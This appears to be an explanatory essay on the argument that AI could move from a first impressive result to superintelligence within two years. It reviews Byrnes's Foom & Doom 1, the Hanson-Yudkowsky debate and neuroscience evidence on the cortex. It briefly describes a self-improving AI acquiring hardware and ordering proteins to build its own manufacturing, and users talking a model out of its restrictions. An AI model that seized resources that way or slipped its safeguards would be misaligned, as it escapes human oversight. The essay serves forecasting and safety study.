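# Fast takeoff after a working AGI design is found: the argument from the brain

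## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from the brain concerns how quickly artificial intelligence could go from modestly useful to far beyond human ability. Its proponents hold that human intelligence rests on a compact learning method in the brain. They expect superhuman AI to follow within months or a couple of years once researchers get an equivalent method working in software, and they expect it to need little hardware or further research. The fullest current statement of the argument is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience. "Foom" is the field's slang for a sudden leap in AI ability.

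Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can work out and do essentially any intellectual task a capable human can, including long projects without human help. Byrnes's example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. Superintelligence means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains.

### Five premises

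The argument needs five premises, each of which can be true or false:

1. Human general ability comes mainly from one learning method. The usual candidate is the method at work in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles perception, language, planning and much else.
2. That method is compact enough for people to write down as a program.
3. A system built on it would train and run cheaply on chips that already exist.
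4. Once such a system does anything impressive, little research remains before superintelligence.
5. Today's leading kind of AI, the large language model, does not get there first. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further.

Byrnes does not defend all five premises equally. He cites the brain as a working example of a single compact method, and he gives several reasons for expecting little research to remain. He guesses that training will be cheap and refers readers to earlier work. He states a belief about language models but declines to argue for it, although the whole scenario depends on that premise.

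The parts of the conclusion also depend on different premises. Takeoff would be fast mostly because little research remains, though training must also be quick, because if each run took as long as a human childhood, even a nearly finished design would need decades to mature. The claim that small hardware is enough depends only on training taking little compute. If that premise is false and the others are true, takeoff could still be fast, but it would happen inside the few companies that own giant data centres. If training takes little compute but a lot of research remains, progress will be slow and thousands of groups can take part. A small team can get all the way only if training takes little compute and little research remains, since ten people can't pay for a giant data centre or do the work of a whole industry.

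The predicted lack of warning depends on more of the premises than any other part of the conclusion. If little research remains, outsiders have less time to see a system that is impressive but still limited. If training is cheap, developers are under no pressure to raise money by selling early versions, and Byrnes expects engineers to spend their time improving the model instead of deploying it. Language models must also have fallen short of superintelligence, because if they had reached it, takeoff would already have happened.

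The claims about one compact method support these parts indirectly, by making them more believable. If human ability comes from hundreds of specialised mechanisms that engineers must find one at a time, no single discovery makes the rest easy. For readers who doubt the account of the cortex, Byrnes also argues that the design of the whole brain still has to fit in the human genome. That argument supports a compact design but not a single method, so it is a weaker reason to expect that little research would remain.

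### Takeoff, timeline and design

Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest importance to superintelligence. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Someone may expect AGI in forty years and still expect the takeoff to last six months. "Fast" here means two years or less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, used the word more narrowly. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff "fast" if it lasted minutes to days and "moderate" if it lasted months or years, so he would call an eighteen-month takeoff moderate.

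Speed also differs from continuity. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls progress continuous if observers could have predicted it by extending earlier trends, however steep. Byrnes expects a takeoff that is both fast and discontinuous, because he thinks the curves relating computing to performance in language models would not apply to a different learning algorithm.

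The five premises concern what would follow if someone found a working AGI design, and they don't imply a date for the discovery. Byrnes argues separately for an estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years", which he holds loosely. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes researchers who are backing alternatives to language models, most notably Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun's design compresses data into an abstract state and makes its predictions in that form, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text directly. A well-funded search makes a discovery more likely, but it doesn't show how close anyone is.

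It is also unclear how new the design would have to be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the ancestry of current systems from the neural networks of the 1950s through the transformer architecture of 2017 to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and language models would share. They would probably share at least one, since a brain is also a neural network. A more recent shared ancestor would weaken the case that AGI would depart completely from existing trends.

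The date of discovery does matter to one premise, that language models will not reach superintelligence first. If the discovery takes twenty-five years, they have twenty-five years to get there. Byrnes thinks they never will, so this doesn't trouble him. Anyone who gives them some chance should trust the premise less the later they expect the discovery to come.

"Design" here means the learning algorithm and architecture that people write, as distinct from the knowledge a system gains in training. About eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and they become surgeons, welders and tax lawyers without anyone modifying it. Byrnes gives the example of a person who starts operating an unfamiliar robot and improves within hours. Many economists expect people to do research and development to fit AI to each new job, and many AI researchers expect AIs to take over that work. Byrnes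 thinks the work will be unnecessary, because a copy of the same design will learn each job as a person would.

Compactness is thus a claim only about the design. A short program can produce a system that learns an enormous amount, so the volume of human expertise is no objection. The superintelligence at the end of a takeoff would not know everything, either. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency, a subject missing from its training. It would spend a day reading and experimenting, then return with a better understanding than an expert's. *Superintelligence 6* reports a stronger objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that faster thought may not speed up progress very much if slower processes soon become the bottleneck.

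### Imitation, reward and FLOP

Imitative learning means learning to output what people produced in the same context. In a language model's first phase of training, developers show it vast amounts of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever came next. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something without an example to copy, a scoring rule rewards the result, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go this way, surpassed the theory people had developed over centuries in training runs of about three days.

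Today's language models learn by both imitation and reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation contributes far more. He illustrates this with an invented task that an untrained network would complete with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises the probability to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation supplied about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Byrnes grants that those last ten bits turn a useless system into a useful one. A commenter on the post adds that bits differ in importance, since a small change to how a model reasons may matter more than many stored facts.

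The distinction affects how much warning there would be before superintelligence. Language models quickly reached human-looking competence through imitation, so they became useful and famous while still far from superintelligent. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" for AGI that learns by the same principles as the human brain, whether engineers copy those principles or reinvent them. He expects it to lack the shortcut of imitation, so it would have to work its way up to human understanding with little to show on the way, and the same ability would then take it further. On this view, the relevance threshold (the point at which a new kind of AI first does something impressive that existing AI cannot) would lie close to superintelligence. In a reply beneath the essay, Ryan Greenblatt disputes this, arguing that developers could mix imitation into the new design as well, which would make weaker versions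 useful earlier.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Forecasters measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, so the length of a run is the total divided by the combined speed of the chips. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A single chip sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need more than six hundred years to do that, and ten thousand such chips would need about three weeks. Byrnes's guess for AGI is a thousandth of GPT-4's total, which ten such chips could complete in about three weeks.

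### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Bostrom's relation for the speed of a takeoff is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so this relation is useful for sorting arguments but cannot produce a forecast by itself. It does imply that the time needed to cross a given range of ability equals the research required divided by the research done per year. A takeoff can be short because the yearly research effort becomes very large or because little research is required.

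The better-known route to fast takeoff is an increase in effort. AI systems begin to do AI research, their successors do it better, and optimisation power rises, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as this happens. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Byrnes attributes this route to *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025. In his reading, *AI 2027* forecasts that recalcitrance will be high and rise steeply, but that effort will rise even more steeply.

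The feedback loop may take a long time to matter. Bostrom calls the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its improvement "crossover". *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of how far an ordinary company can be from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google's own work speeds up by about 0.05%, which makes almost no difference.

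Byrnes argues instead from low recalcitrance. He believes that AI research is hard at present because researchers are working on the wrong design. With the right one, he expects that getting from a first impressive result to superintelligence would take so little work that an ordinary number of people could do it quickly, even with no increase in effort. Recursive self-improvement could still happen, but it would only shorten the end of an already short period. Byrnes reasons that by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, it already has the general competence whose sudden arrival was in dispute.

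Bostrom similarly allowed that recalcitrance could be very low if one last key insight arrived when everything else was ready. A commenter on the reading guide replied that this rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project, since the point has no particular connection with intelligence. This is a good reply if the argument leaves out the premises about the brain. Those premises are best understood as an attempt to supply the connection, by giving a reason specific to intelligence for thinking that one compact and powerful thing remains undiscovered.

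The two routes require different evidence. Forecasters can track the effort route by measuring the share of research that AI does and how much faster the research goes. They can learn very little from these measurements about recalcitrance under a design that nobody has found.

### Warning time and data centres

The length of the takeoff needs its own estimate, separate from the date of AGI, because it affects how much safety work can wait. There is a reasonable case for postponing much of that work until AGI is nearer, and Byrnes concedes part of it in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022, since revised), where he says the research will be easier when there is AGI code to run tests on. A slow takeoff would leave years for that research. CeSIA gives an everyday example of safety work on an existing system, in which developers discover that users can talk a model out of its restrictions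 and fix the weakness in the next release. If the first impressive system is followed by superintelligence within two years, there may be time for only a few such fixes, and if it takes only a few weeks, there may be time for none.

Whether AGI requires large data centres affects who could build it and who could stop them. Giant facilities are few and hard to hide, and a government can find out what is running in them. If a handful of chips is enough, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence, and he thinks monitoring data centres would help only marginally. Even then, the chips already in data centres could run a great many copies of a powerful system soon after the first one exists. CeSIA calls this large existing stock of chips a hardware overhang.

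## Which version of the claim to test

Proponents have made at least four versions of the claim since 2008. The versions differ in when the takeoff starts, when it ends and what drives it, so their durations don't measure the same thing. Byrnes, for example, expects a takeoff of at most two years, but he counts from when a system using the brain's learning method first does something impressive. That could be several years after researchers understand the method. If they work it out in 2035, his estimate therefore doesn't imply superintelligence by 2037.

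The reverse mistake is more dangerous. In an older post, Byrnes gave a figure of ten years, counted from when the method is understood. If the first impressive system appeared in 2035 and a forecaster counted the ten years from then, safety researchers would plan to finish by 2045, even though Byrnes would expect superintelligence by 2037.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and he imagined an AI that could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a forum review of the debate's predictions, opens with that definition.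 In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson described the scenario's starting point as a cheap AI of low ability, running unnoticed in a basement.

Yudkowsky's case from the brain begins with how surprising humans were. His *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched the whole history of life but have never seen an intelligent creature. The believer expects brains with language to design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The sceptic answers that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing complex machines, and that hominids have so far produced only handaxes. Even the believer's boldest guess is only that, after another billion years of evolution, brains might design a thousand-part machine in a decade.

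The sceptic then asks about chimpanzees, reasoning that they share 95% of their genome with hominids and so should be about 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer can only suggest reasons why a small difference in brains might make a huge difference in results. Learning might compound during childhood, or there might be a threshold where one missing part stops the whole machine from working. Similarly, a few changes to the architecture of an AI could open a lead that nobody else can close. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky conceded that this was a surface analogy, meant to stop people dismissing a prediction because it sounds absurd. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guessed that the human lead came from a series of steps, each encouraging the next, in which better modelling of other minds led to better self-modelling, then to language and politics. That is a reasonable precedent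 for a run of improvements that feed each other, but a poor one for a single decisive discovery.

Hanson doubted that a few insights could do so much. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help a team make better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few small groups have looked better placed to race ahead by using their own tools to build better ones, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools also take thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

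Hanson thought much the same about minds. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he predicted that superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from a vast stock of mental content and from computing power, and he gave new architecture little credit for recent successes in AI. He drew partly on Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired for its design. Lenat had concluded that machines learn slowly because they know so little, and went on to build Cyc, a giant database of facts entered by hand. Hanson kept his view despite the example of the human brain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributed human language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, but said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

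They also disagreed about whether a lead would last. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes don't cross between species, whereas human inventions spread by imitation and communication. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would gain mostly by rewriting its own mental machinery, and that people cannot install a better cortical algorithm in their heads. Hanson replied that other AIs could, and asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest. He supported this with the history of growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counted only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and permanently raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more evenly each time. Hanson calls this a weak guide to the future, but thinks it should make people hesitate to believe that AI's ability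 to redesign itself would be enough to cause a fourth event concentrated in one project.

This dispute over sharing is mainly about who gets ahead and only indirectly about how long takeoff lasts. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects leaks to make takeoff even faster.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which judges the debate by later evidence, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, which the leading AI systems have never needed. Hanson did better on architecture, because he had expected the field to converge on some architecture and it converged on neural networks, largely the transformer. He also did better on computing. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, but AI improved between 2012 and 2020 by using amounts of computing power that doubled about every six months. The review also gives Hanson the point about sharing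 between systems, but commenters disputed that because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch.

This evidence concerns methods that people did find, so it doesn't rule out an undiscovered algorithm. Content evidently matters a great deal, but a learning system can gather it without anyone typing it in. Hanson's content objection therefore counts against a brain-like design only if gathering the content takes a long time or a lot of computing.

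Yudkowsky never derived his "weeks or hours" from a model. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he argued that a self-improving AI would take off gradually only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law, which he thought unlikely. A commenter objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't accept an hour or a day as possible while ruling out six months. The objection is sound when applied to the "weeks or hours" estimate. Forecasters can use the 2008 debate as an argument that takeoff might be abrupt, but not as an estimate of how long it would take.

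### Self-improvement as the engine

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast his position as a question about returns, meaning how much more capacity for mental work an AI gains from the mental work it puts into improving itself.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Engineers describe a reactor by *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky wants to find the equivalent of *k* for thought,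 though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium, and he sketches what would follow from different values.

Self-improvement fizzles if each gain requires exponentially more work than the last. If *w* units of work produce a gain of log *w* in base ten, a million units produce a gain of 6, and adding those 6 units back into the work raises the gain only to about 6.000003. If *k* is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson. If *k* is far above one, the first AI to sustain its own improvement rewrites its software or acquires more hardware. Once it can design proteins, it orders them from commercial laboratories and uses them to begin building its own advanced manufacturing.

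Yudkowsky's evidence for a high value again comes from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If intelligence had become exponentially harder to improve, the later step should have taken much longer. Selection on brains may have intensified, which would hide rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies that evolution can't make much use of extra pressure when each change has to wait for earlier ones to spread, and he notes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Hanson would agree about the anatomy, but he infers that architecture matters little, while Yudkowsky infers that small changes to it can matter enormously. We can't tell from the fossils alone who is right. The fossils are also evidence of how hard it was for natural selection to improve intelligence, which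 may differ a good deal from how hard it would be for an engineer or an AI.

The argument also relies on a low opinion of human institutions. Seven billion brains add up to something like 10²⁶ operations per second, which seems far beyond any single machine. Yudkowsky discounts this total heavily because most people aren't scientists, scientists spend years learning what others already know, and they exchange ideas through speech, which carries little information. Even at their best, they probably use their brains inefficiently. The chess program Deep Rybka was far stronger than Garry Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what a brain performs. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing as humanity devotes to the relevant problems. Some discount is plausible, but he doesn't measure how large it should be.

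Yudkowsky argues in his 2013 paper that a self-improving AI might start an intelligence explosion while less intelligent than a human computer scientist, provided it searched more efficiently than evolution. His reason is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. He puts the chance that any given advance over previous systems would set off the explosion at well below 50%. He had also become somewhat more open to the idea of AI projects sharing improvements, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by borrowing from each other. He still leaned towards a single winner, because large enough returns on self-improvement would make a lead of a few days impossible to close. The paper doesn't estimate how long the whole process would take.

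Jacob Cannell, an engineer, disputes the speed of the loop in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). If an AI improves itself by designing a better architecture or learning algorithm, it has to train the successor before it gains anything. Cannell reckoned that all the world's high-end AI chips together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a day, that training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each further level might take ten times more. At the upper figure, one step beyond human level would take all those chips ten days. At the lower figure, Cannell allows perhaps three steps in a week, but the third alone would need ten days. The stock of chips has grown since 2023, and an AI that could edit its own program without retraining would avoid this limit. Otherwise, the calculation makes a takeoff over a weekend look implausible, but it is easily compatible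 with one that lasts several months.

### From understanding to industry

Byrnes's earlier version of the claim, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), has a much longer timescale. He was replying to a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The lifetime anchor is an estimate of the compute needed to train AGI, based on how much computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because companies could already have afforded such a training run and had not produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. Byrnes answered that having the money doesn't help a company that doesn't know the algorithm.

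His estimate therefore covers the time from when people understand the algorithm to when industrial systems for training it all the way to transformative AI are tested, optimised and in wide use. He thought it "plausible" that this would take less than ten years, by which he meant a probability above about 25%. That doesn't make ten years his median. He also adopted his premises for the sake of argument, including that no other kind of AI gets there first, and said he didn't exactly believe them.

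The period has two main parts. Byrnes guessed that it would take three to six years to turn a graduate student's rough code into fast, dependable software with suitable chips and trained staff. He thought it plausible that waiting for training runs would add less than five years. Together these could take nearly eleven years, so his own figures allow the period to exceed ten.

### From first impressive result to superintelligence

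*Foom & Doom 1* starts counting later. Byrnes describes the gap as running from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, but he counts from the relevance threshold, which excludes the years when the new method really is obscure. One sign of having reached that threshold would be that many people see the method as a path to AGI in the very near future.

From there he expects superintelligence to take between zero and two years, based on a guess that 0–30 person-years of research would remain. The figure could literally be zero because a single training run might pass the relevance threshold and reach superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. The period ends when superintelligence exists, even if only in a laboratory whose staff are still testing it, whereas his 2021 period ends with systems already in wide use. He thinks developers who chose to go slowly could extend the period by months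 at best.

His two estimates can both be right because they start from different events, and much of the engineering happens between those events. Researchers might understand the method in year 0, then spend five years making it run fast on many chips, producing only small demonstrations. In year 5 a system does something remarkable, and a year later there is superintelligence. Takeoff has lasted one year, but six have passed since the discovery, and industrial use may take longer still. Byrnes argues that this order of events is likely because nobody would sit through a year-long training run if a few months of work on the software could make the same run much faster.

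That is sensible, but in the history Byrnes used in 2021, much of the engineering came after the first impressive result. He based his engineering estimate on deep learning, counting about seven years from AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. AlexNet was already impressive, and Google's specialised chips and the standard programming tools TensorFlow and PyTorch came three or four years later, once people had a reason to build them. If a brain-like method follows the same course, a rough prototype will impress people first, and several years of engineering will follow during the takeoff. Byrnes can reply that most of the chips, money and expertise now exist and would carry over, which is why he shortened seven years to between three and six. But his two-year limit still requires nearly all of the remaining work to come before the first impressive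 result. If more of it comes afterwards, the length of the takeoff will be closer to his 2021 estimate.

Byrnes disagrees here with both Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual progress. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI doing AI research, which he traces to Yudkowsky's belief that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even more so. Byrnes pictures the end of takeoff as a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, sped up and in telepathic contact. Yudkowsky would point out that these copies could improve their own algorithms further. Byrnes agrees, but questions whether further improvement would still matter by then.

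Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree about whether an AI can become skilled at AI research before it has general ability. Yudkowsky's 2013 account allows for an AI that is narrowly good at improving AI and becomes generally intelligent as a result. Byrnes doubts this because he expects research skill to come only as part of general competence.

Evidence against one version may therefore not count against the other. If self-improvement has steep diminishing returns, the explosion Yudkowsky described in 2013 would stall, but Byrnes's takeoff could still happen without it. If much research remains to be done, Byrnes's estimate is wrong, but Yudkowsky's explosion could still happen, because AIs might do that research quickly. Cannell's retraining limit applies fully to a loop of many generations, but matters much less if one or two training runs are enough.

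### The versions side by side

Critics' figures may and do cover different periods. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a passage in which Hanson describes a transition lasting roughly a decade. He was extrapolating from earlier changes in the growth of the whole economy, so his figure could be correct even if a laboratory went from its first impressive system to its first superintelligence in months.

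| Version | Start | End | Duration claimed | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's side in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008 posts) | Unnoticed AI of low ability | AI far ahead of everything else | Hours to weeks | A few architectural insights, then self-improvement |
| Yudkowsky (2013) | AI sustains its own improvement, possibly below human level | Superintelligence with its own advanced manufacturing | No figure | Self-improvement with high returns |
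| *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) | People understand the brain's learning method | Widely used industrial systems for training transformative AI | Under 10 years (probability above about 25%) | Engineering and training |
| *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) | First clearly impressive result | Superintelligence, perhaps not deployed | 0–2 years | Little research left; self-improvement optional |

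Byrnes's 2025 version is the one to test because it gives a starting point that outsiders might recognise and a duration that could turn out to be wrong, and because it rests directly on the premises about the brain. His 2021 version is more cautious and is the one to fall back on if much of the engineering has to wait until the method has impressed people.

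## Is the cortex one general learning method?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers that differ in their neurons and connections. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm, and that its areas do different jobs because they receive different inputs and training signals. Byrnes believes both this hypothesis and that the algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. The two beliefs need separate evidence, since the cortex could run a single algorithm while another part of the brain contributes more to human intelligence.

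### Mountcastle's column

The hypothesis grew out of recordings that the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle made in the 1950s from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons in a vertical line through the layers responded to similar stimuli, and he called each such group a column. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, physiologists later applied it to many sensory areas and some higher ones, and Mountcastle came to regard the column as the elementary unit of the whole cortex. In 1978 he proposed that every area performs the same basic operation, so that visual cortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes.

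Anatomists have had trouble finding the cortex's proposed repeating unit, the column. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), which discusses whether scientists should retire the term, explains that responses change abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no boundaries there. Mountcastle responded by proposing a much narrower unit, the minicolumn, with stronger connections up and down than sideways. Better methods have since produced evidence against the minicolumn too. In one reconstruction, 90% of synapses reached neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside it.

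In a 2005 review for the cortical column's fiftieth anniversary, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded that the column may have no function. They relied partly on comparisons between species. For example, columns that favour one eye appear in some animals but not in their close relatives, which suggests that vision doesn't depend on them.

This criticism makes "100 million repeating units" a loose description. It weakens the hypothesis less, because the hypothesis requires a common learning rule but not separate modules. The artificial networks behind language models, for example, use one training rule throughout and have no columns.

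### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The best-known experiments in favour of uniformity come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Researchers there took newborn ferrets and removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex developed while receiving visual signals.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared four of these ferrets with three normal ones. In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. The rewired auditory cortex developed both features. Its neurons were as selective as those in normal visual cortex, in recordings from 42 cells in one and 48 in the other. Its patches were larger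 and less regular, and it had about 1.1 "pinwheel centres", the points around which patches for different angles meet, per square millimetre, against 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections were more regular than in ordinary auditory cortex but less regular than in visual cortex. The input had evidently shaped much of the tissue's organisation, but the tissue kept some of its original character.

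A later experiment tested whether ferrets could see with this cortex. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light reached only the rewired pathway, the ferrets responded to it as a light. Destroying the normal visual relay made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex badly impaired their response to light without affecting their response to sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones using the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with the normal one.

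In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but dispute the usual interpretation. They reserve "reorganisation" for cases in which tissue acquires a computation it never had before, and they doubt this ever happens. Detecting a light is a generic task, and auditory cortex may always have been capable of it, because auditory and visual cortex receive input in the same layer and then amplify and sharpen it with similar circuits. The original experimenters suggested much the same explanation.

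This explanation is a good objection to the popular idea that the brain can rewire itself to do anything, but it supports Byrnes's case for uniformity. If auditory cortex could process vision because it already worked like visual cortex, the two areas share at least part of a method.

The experiments don't show how far the sharing extends. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, argued that neuroscientists still had no consensus on whether a standard cortical circuit exists. In their accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions*, they point out that every successful rewiring involved the primary sensory areas, where signals from the senses first reach the cortex. These areas may share a pattern recogniser that frontal areas lack. The technique also relies on chemical cues that guide growing fibres, and the visual and auditory pathways share some of those cues.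 By 2014, nobody appeared to have published a successful attempt to send vision to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. In 2023, Makin and Krakauer still called the likely result an open question. The lack of a success is only weak evidence against uniformity, because we don't know how many laboratories tried.

### Blindness and early injury

*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews brain-scanning studies of people blind from birth. Their "visual" cortex becomes active during spoken language, mental arithmetic and tasks that demand self-control, all of which are less similar to vision than hearing is. It responds more strongly to meaningful words and to sentences with more complex grammar, and people with stronger responses do better on grammatical tasks. Several studies find weaker or less specialised responses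 in people who lost their sight as adults. This is roughly what one would expect if the cortex began life with a general learning algorithm and its inputs determined what it learned to do.

Activity on a scan doesn't prove that a brain area contributes to a task. Makin and Krakauer suggest that non-visual signals reach the visual cortex in everyone and are stronger when vision is absent. They also doubt the experiments that look most like proof. In one, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the back of the brain, and blind readers made twice as many errors in Braille. But the pulses impaired reading more there than over the area that handles touch in the reading hand, which ought to matter more, and repeated pulses can affect distant tissue.

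Xiao and colleagues reply that amplifying old signals doesn't seem enough to explain responses that depend on the particular task and its difficulty, though they accept that nobody has conclusively demonstrated an entirely new computation. They also report that much of the cortex's organisation is stable. In blind people, patterns of activity in the visual cortex still follow the layout of a visual field they have never used, and an area that tracks moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches. This stability is consistent with Byrnes's view, since he thinks genes lay down the large-scale connections between areas, but it is equally consistent with the view that cortical areas are specialised.

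Recovery from early brain injury is weaker evidence for one general learning method than it first appears, because language moves to specific areas. Adults who lose language after a stroke often never fully regain it. But when a large stroke damages the left side of the brain in infancy, language can develop in the normal range on the right side, in areas that exactly mirror the usual ones, according to *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* (2024). Similarly, *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy* (2026) reports that in people who had surgery on the left hemisphere in childhood, anatomical changes on the right side are concentrated in the counterparts of language areas.

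Those counterparts already play some part in language in healthy people, so Makin and Krakauer see no need to suppose they took on a new function. Recovery also has limits. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* (2024) notes that children who had strokes around birth often score below their peers well into middle childhood, though epilepsy accounts for much of the gap. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (2024) found that patients who had visual areas removed from one hemisphere in childhood have trouble recognising faces and objects but not words.

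If any patch of cortex could do any job equally well, we might expect language to move wherever there was room. A supporter of uniformity can answer that a learning algorithm needs the right inputs and outputs, which the mirror-image area already has. Both sides can explain where language goes, so these cases are weak evidence for either.

### Parts that learn and parts that supply goals

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a structure deep in the brain that helps choose actions). Together they make up about 90% of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks they "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones until they have learned something. The steering subsystem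 consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from birth and supplies reflexes, drives and rewards. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run.

Even in a cortex that learns from scratch, genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so it isn't a blank slate. It needn't be uniform either. Byrnes says that 50,000 areas with 50,000 different learning algorithms would still count as learning from scratch. But if the cortex is uniform, it must learn most of what it does, because otherwise nothing would explain how one algorithm comes to handle both vision and grammar.

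This matters because much of his evidence supports learning from scratch but has little bearing on uniformity. For example, Byrnes cites researchers who argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and acquires it gradually during the first year and beyond. He admits that experiments on infants are hard to interpret, since a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

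Another example is the granule cell, a kind of tiny neuron. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and many areas of the cortex have them too. Granule cells appear to combine nearby inputs at random, and even genetically identical fruit flies differ in how their equivalent cells connect. Later parts of the pathway cannot use these random mixtures until they learn which ones are informative. This is a strong reason to think such circuits learn from scratch, but two circuits that learn from scratch could use quite different learning rules.

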